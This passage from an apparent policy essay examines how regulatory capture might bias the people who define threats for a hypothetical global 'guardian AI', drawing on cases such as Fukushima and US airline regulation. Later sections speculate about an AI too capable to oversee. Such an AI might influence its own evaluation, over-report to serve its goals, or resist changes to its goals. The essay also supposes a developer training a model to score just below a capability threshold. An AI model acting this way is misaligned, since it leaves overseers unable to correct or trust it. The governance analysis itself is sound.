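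In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders discussed a similar plan from Senator Bernie Sanders for a public fund that would own AI shares. They argued that companies would accept government ownership because they expected to gain more from favourable policies than they gave up. They also warned that public ownership would encourage the government to remove regulations and suppress competition. The senator's two proposals could therefore conflict, because a government that owned AI shares would lose money by banning the companies' most valuable products.

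### Excluded firms and rival states

Excluded firms would be much better placed to resist than users. If the exemptions cost each of 20 firms $300 million a year, the firms would be few enough to organise and would have a lot to gain. Start-ups that had not yet been founded would have no lobbyists. But the existing firms would probably campaign for exemptions of their own rather than for an end to the arrangement. This could lower prices for users, but it would also increase the number of companies doing something the ban was meant to prevent.

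A state with no exempt developers could refuse to cooperate unless some of its own were exempted. Suppose each exempt developer has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing the accident that the ban is meant to prevent, and these risks are independent. With five developers, the chance of at least one accident is 4.9 per cent a year. If a rival state obtains exemptions for another five, the exemptions are shared more fairly, but the chance almost doubles, to 9.6 per cent.

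The state could also build its own AI instead of cooperating. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* that a Nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time it was ready, somebody might have an ordinary AI one level more intelligent, which would make the Nanny obsolete. An enormous international project might avoid this, but Chalmers doubted that governments could coordinate it. He also warned that one breakaway project could leave the world worse off than if nobody had attempted a Nanny. Every exemption that favoured one country's companies would give other countries more reason to break away.

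This gives rival states bargaining power that users lack. Two of them might even agree to no exemptions, if each would rather give up the technology than let only the other have it. The developers would then lose their extra $10 billion, but users would lose the products altogether.

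## What the cases share, and which mechanisms would reach a guardian AI's threat definers

In most of the cases below, a small group stood to gain from a decision that few others were watching. The evidence that the group caused the decision varies widely.

| Case | Decision at stake | Who benefited | Main mechanism | Evidence of capture | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American truck weight limits, early 1930s | How heavy a truck could safely be | Railroads | Material interest | Moderate, since most of it comes from the rules themselves | Truckers' lawsuits, then Stigler's comparison of states 40 years later |
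| American airline regulation, 1938–1978 | Who could fly each route, and at what fare | Established airlines | Material interest | Fairly strong, though the airlines' part is hard to prove | Senate hearings, and cheaper flights within single states |
| Workplace chemical limits | How much of a chemical workers could breathe | Chemical manufacturers | Information dependence | Fairly strong on influence, weaker on harm | Two consultants traced unpublished company evidence |
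| Japanese nuclear safety | Which accidents a plant had to withstand | Electric utilities | Material interest and information dependence | Strong for delayed rules, weaker for the 1992 text on blackouts | The Fukushima accident, a parliamentary inquiry and later trials |
| American bank supervision before 2008 | How risky each asset was | Large banks | Shared outlook | Weak, because economic theory and politics explain much of it | The financial crisis |
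| American patents | Which applications deserved a patent | Law firms that hired examiners, and their clients | Revolving door | Strong for favouritism, but not for any explicit deal | Researchers matched decisions to later jobs |
| American drug approval | When the evidence of safety was good enough | Large companies, and the first to treat a disease | Disputed, since familiarity with a company may explain it | Weak | Statistical studies of approval times |
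| AI developers' safety frameworks | Which capabilities need testing | The developers | Companies write their own lists | Not capture in the strict sense | Developers published the old and new versions |

The strength of the evidence depends partly on who kept the records. Castleman and Ziem found old minutes of the chemical committee in government files, but ACGIH's board refused to let them see its own copies from the previous ten years. A weak entry in the table may therefore mean either that little capture occurred or that nobody could see it. The table also can't show how common capture is, because researchers mostly study bodies that have failed or look suspicious.

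The events in these institutions were observed. The claim that the same pressures would act on the people who write a guardian AI's threat definition is an inference, and it is only as strong as the similarity between their circumstances and those of earlier regulators. Any claim that depends on how the guardian itself would behave is speculative.

### Material interest

Material interest led to capture where a few parties had a lot at stake, somebody with power over the rule wanted what they could offer, and the losers were too scattered to object. The first and third conditions would probably hold for a guardian AI's threat definers, because the threat definition could close a company's business in every country at once, and people rarely miss products that never existed. The second depends on who the definers are. Governments want tax revenue and military advantage. A panel of scientists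 with secure salaries might not want either, but whoever appoints the panel might.

The direction of the bias would depend on who organised. If the whole industry lobbied together, the list would probably be too narrow, since every developer saves money when a danger stays off it. If a few developers had privileged access, they would want a list aimed at their rivals and exemptions for themselves. The railroads sought both when they pressed for the ICC to regulate truckers and won their own exemption from antitrust law.

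Governments could also distort the list through what Mehta calls the inverse of capture, where the regulator itself is the threat. He warns that a public body that collects reports about dangerous AI could use them to spy on companies' capabilities. It could also order companies to install back doors, or punish those that had fallen out of political favour. A government with that much influence over a guardian would tend to make its list too broad, for example by including an opponent's software. Mehta supports his warning with abrupt changes in American AI policy rather than a case of such abuse, and extending it to a guardian is speculative.

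### Information dependence

The chemical committee depended on companies because they held the data, no law made them share it, and the committee could not afford its own research. Even honest regulators in that position have little evidence to work with. West Germany had adopted ACGIH's limits in 1955. Castleman and Ziem report that West German authorities later reviewed the basis for their own list and judged that fewer than 10 per cent of the limits rested on adequate animal tests and field experience.

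A company can also have better evidence than it acts on. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) describes facts about Fukushima that became public only through court cases between 2017 and 2019. In spring 2008, an engineering company working for TEPCO used the government's earthquake forecast to calculate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the plant, which stood 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO's tsunami specialists began studying plans for a breakwater and a seawall, but on 31 July a senior nuclear executive, Sakae Muto, decided to ask the civil engineers' society for more research and keep the old design height in the meantime. The specialists' group manager saw this as "buying time". One of his engineers testified that he had been pretty sure the research would still predict a large tsunami. A regulator who relied on TEPCO's official design height was using a figure that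 the company's own specialists no longer believed.

AI developers hold similar evidence about their unreleased models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know so much more than they do. Anyone who wrote a guardian's first list before the guardian existed would probably be in the same position. This is one of the safest inferences from existing regulators to a guardian's definers.

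Each company has a reason to report dangers in its competitors' products, so some dangers would come out. But competitors can't test one another's unreleased models, and no company gains an advantage by exposing a danger that all their products share. If every chatbot weakened people's ability to think for themselves, no developer would profit from proving it. The list of threats would therefore probably omit mainly dangers that the whole industry wanted to hide. For other dangers, it might be biased against companies with observant rivals.

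Publishing every submission to the definers would help outsiders spot gaps but would be a poor guide to who had influence. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they had rejected, which Love attributes to their wanting a record they could defend in court.

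### The revolving door

In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's volume, Luigi Zingales explains why regulators find it hard not to cater to an industry. Their skills are often of little use elsewhere, many of their best job prospects are in the industry, and the industry follows their work more closely than the public does. Patent examiners also had wide discretion and a choice of possible employers.

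Similar behaviour occurs in private firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research on credit rating analysts, who gave higher ratings to companies that later hired them, though only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A second study found roughly the same bias in another group of analysts, but these analysts were also more accurate overall. As Eckstein and colleagues argued, the effect also differs between agencies, so the patent office's figures are not a reliable guide to a new body.

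The basic conditions for capture would probably hold for a guardian AI's threat definers. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models ways to regulate AI, notes that people qualified to work in an industry often have the knowledge and contacts that its regulator needs. It adds that if being first to market is valuable enough, companies may be able to offer regulators more than the government can.

Under a guardian AI, a definer who banned most advanced AI research would also eliminate most of the jobs she was qualified for. If the ban exempted five laboratories, they would be almost the only employers left in her field. She would therefore have a personal reason to prefer a narrow ban or, failing that, generous exemptions for the laboratories most likely to hire her. None of the earlier cases tests this incentive, because a patent examiner who rejects an application does not close the law firm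 that filed it.

One remedy would be to pay definers for life on condition that they never work for a developer. Paying a hundred definers $500,000 a year each would cost $50 million a year, which is little compared with exemptions that might be worth billions. The payments would not deter someone who cared more about doing research than about the money, as many of the best candidates probably do.

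### Shared outlook

Kwak's conditions for cultural capture include frequent contact with an industry and admiration for it. The people who define threats for a guardian AI would probably meet these conditions, because they would need to understand advanced AI and would know many of the people building it.

The empirical evidence is weaker for cultural capture than for the other mechanisms. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that the hard part of his research was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology".

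The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, published a rival account of the 2008 crisis that stresses miscalculation. After many American mortgage lenders failed in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators based capital requirements on risk and came to prefer that investors in the capital markets, rather than lenders, bear the risk of mortgages. On this account, those responses contributed to the 2008 crisis. According to the same study, pressure from Wall Street also did much to shape the rules on mortgage finance, so its explanation overlaps with capture. Definers appointed soon after an AI disaster could make a similar mistake without anybody's influence, by building their list of threats around that disaster.

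A shared outlook could make the list of threats too narrow or too broad. People who have spent their careers building chatbots may find it hard to see them as a hazard, and those who have long worried about superintelligence may want to ban harmless research that resembles it. The most likely blind spot is the guardian itself. Its builders would presumably switch it on only if they thought it safe, and definers who agreed with them might list every other powerful AI but leave out the guardian, the most powerful of all. This is speculation about people's attitudes, but Japan's nuclear regulators did share the utilities' belief that the plants were already safe.

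### When no official can look away

Much of the influence in these cases worked through people who applied a rule rather than those who wrote it. Patent examiners favoured particular firms, and Japan's nuclear regulator let TEPCO run years late with its earthquake checks. A guardian that applied its definition to everyone alike would end such leniency, which would be an improvement.

Companies would have more reason to influence the definition of a threat if a guardian AI caught every violation. Suppose a ban costs a developer $100 million a year when every violation is caught, and proportionately less when some are missed. If human inspectors catch 30 per cent, keeping the product off the list is worth $30 million a year to the developer. With the guardian, it is worth $100 million. The inference that companies would then put more money and effort into influencing the list assumes only that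 they respond to how much they stand to lose.

Companies could also manipulate the measurements that an automatic rule relies on. Mehta describes how banks chose favourable assumptions when they used their own models to work out their capital requirements, and how regulators responded with a floor. A bank must now use a figure for its risk-weighted assets that is at least 72.5 per cent of what a standard method gives, even if its own model gives less.

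A developer could similarly train a dangerous model to score just below a guardian's capability threshold, and the guardian might let it through despite applying the threshold perfectly. Whoever chose the test would then matter as much as whoever chose the threshold, though the test would get less attention.

### When the guardian supplies the evidence

Once a guardian was running, its threat definers would probably learn about new dangers mainly from the guardian, because nothing else would monitor as much. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) describes a related problem with systems that learn from rewards by trial and error. Designers simplify the information such a system receives and so decide which signals matter. If the system comes to dominate its field, its sensors become the field's main source of information, and public agencies may reorganise the field to suit the system.

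A guardian AI built to watch large data centres would report dangers in large data centres. The people who define threats for it might respond by tightening the rules for data centres and never consider other dangers. The builders would then have influenced the list of threats through their choice of sensors, without writing any of it.

Goertzel expected his Nanny to recognise dangerous inventions easily. He compared it to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison is reassuring about detection, but it also implies that humans could not oversee the Nanny, since chimps could not check their supervisor's report.

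Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that the usual checks might all fail together because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge performance. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its officials and replace them. If an AI were far more capable than its overseers, they could not follow its reasons, evaluate its answers or tell when it deserved a penalty. The AI might also anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it. Rost's argument applies to Goertzel's Nanny, but much less to a collection of narrow systems that people could still understand.

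A lot therefore depends on whether people could check individual cases. Suppose a guardian stops 1,000 projects a year, reports that all of them were dangerous, and is wrong about 100 of them. Investigators re-examine 50 of the 1,000 at random. If they always recognise a harmless project, they have a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. If they recognise only one harmless project in ten, the chance falls to about 40 per cent. Even a perfect audit of this kind would miss dangers the guardian failed to report.

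If the threat definers depended on the guardian's reports, their list of threats would probably be too broad, because Goertzel's Nanny would have a reason to report anything that might get in the way of its goals. Rost adds that the role of such a system would tend to grow. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it had done well, an emergency might push it beyond its mandate, and vague boundaries would let it claim neighbouring problems. All of this is speculative, since it depends on the abilities and goals of a system that nobody has built.

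### With nothing left to compare

People often noticed the failures in the table by comparing one place, or one set of decisions, with another, as the airline reformers did. Japan shows that such comparisons help but are not enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Dark and Dangerous* says that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule on station blackouts in 1988, after more than a decade of strenuous objections from the industry. The Japan Times' *Nuclear power plant collusion* (2012) says that Japan set up its review in 1991 because preparing for long blackouts had become compulsory abroad. Foreign rules prompted the review, although the utilities then got the outcome they wanted. If a single definition applied worldwide, there would be no foreign rules to prompt such a review.

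Disasters exposed the Japanese and banking failures, where the definitions of danger had been too narrow. If a guardian AI's definition were too broad, no disaster would expose the mistake, so it could last much longer.

Even a useless guardian might look successful for decades. If the chance of a catastrophe without a guardian is 1 per cent a year, fifty years without a catastrophe would happen about 60 per cent of the time with a useless guardian, and always with a perfect one. Fifty such years should therefore raise the odds that the guardian is perfect rather than useless by a factor of only about 1.7. They also would not show which entries on its list had mattered.

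Rost makes a similar point about any very capable system in government. Its actions might change the world so much that people could hardly estimate what would have happened without it. He suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results. Preventing rare catastrophes is nearly the opposite kind of area.

Perfect enforcement would also stop people from showing that a rule was wrong by breaking it. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, July 2026), Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney argue that same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana became legal only because a counterculture had first been able to experiment with them. The Texas fruit growers who ran overweight trucks also eventually got their limit raised. This is a poor argument for tolerating experiments with engineered viruses, where one rule-breaker could kill millions.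 It is a better argument for tolerating violations of a ban that has spread to harmless research, because breaking it safely would provide evidence against it.

The definers could deliberately preserve some comparisons. Goertzel thought people should get a feel for a Nanny before giving it too much power, and they could do that by trying it in a few countries first. The definers could also license isolated laboratories to work on a sample of the less dangerous banned technologies and see whether the expected harms appeared. Because such an exemption would be valuable, drawing the licence holders by lot from qualified applicants would be safer than letting officials choose them.

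Mehta proposes sunset clauses for his public coordinator, which would end its powers unless the legislature renewed them. A guardian's threat definition could expire in the same way. Expiry would prevent a definition from surviving only because nobody could prove it wrong, though it would not produce new evidence. The guardian would also have to accept changes to its goals, which Goertzel's Nanny would strongly resist.

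### Why the definers might do better

A capable AI could make the definers much less dependent on industry. Stokinger's committee relied so heavily on what companies told it because it could not test hundreds of chemicals itself. A guardian might run the tests, inspect unreleased models and detect when a company had sent only its favourable studies. This is speculative, but if it worked, it would remove the main weakness the chemical committee had. It would help more with later revisions than with the first list, which the definers would have to write before they had a guardian.

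Using several AIs from different builders would reduce the risk of relying on one. Rost thinks systems that check each other might solve the problem of a single point of failure. They would need to make different mistakes, though, or they could fail together. Mehta lists several things that AI companies' systems may share, including training data and base models.

Rival governments could check one another too. A state whose companies lost out from an entry on the list would have the scientists and money to challenge it. This check should work best against a list aimed at rivals and worst against omissions that suit every government involved. For example, if they all had military AI programmes, none would gain much from proposing to list military AI.

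The European Union has used a check of this kind. In 2012, as Rost recounts, twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed EU regulation on the right to collective action, such as strikes. Their objections forced the European Commission to review the proposal, which it then withdrew. But the Commission said it did so because the proposal lacked support among member governments, not because it accepted the parliaments' objections. A right to object may achieve little for states that don't already have political power.

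*Both eyes open* similarly argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties would be harder to capture than a single public one. But regulators that compete for companies' business have a reason to be lenient, as the Office of Thrift Supervision seems to have been with the lenders whose fees supported it. The paper does not claim to have solved this problem, and calls for formal tests to detect collusion.

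Finally, experts may share an outlook because it is correct. Toxicologists agree that lead is poisonous because the evidence shows that it is. A shared belief is more likely to reflect capture if it does not change when new evidence goes against the industry. Definers could make this easier to check by stating in advance what findings would lead them to add a danger to their list or remove one. Outsiders could then see whether they did what they said.

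TEPCO's tsunami specialists show that people inside an industry can reach conclusions it does not want. They worked for the company and presumably shared much of its outlook, but they still concluded that the plant needed new defences. Okuyama reports that they tried again in 2009, proposing a team from several departments to plan the work, and the company rejected that too. A rule that kept everyone from the industry away from the regulator would have excluded some of the people with the best evidence. Letting them report to the regulator without going through their managers would have been more useful. A guardian's definers would need a similar way to hear from engineers inside AI companies.
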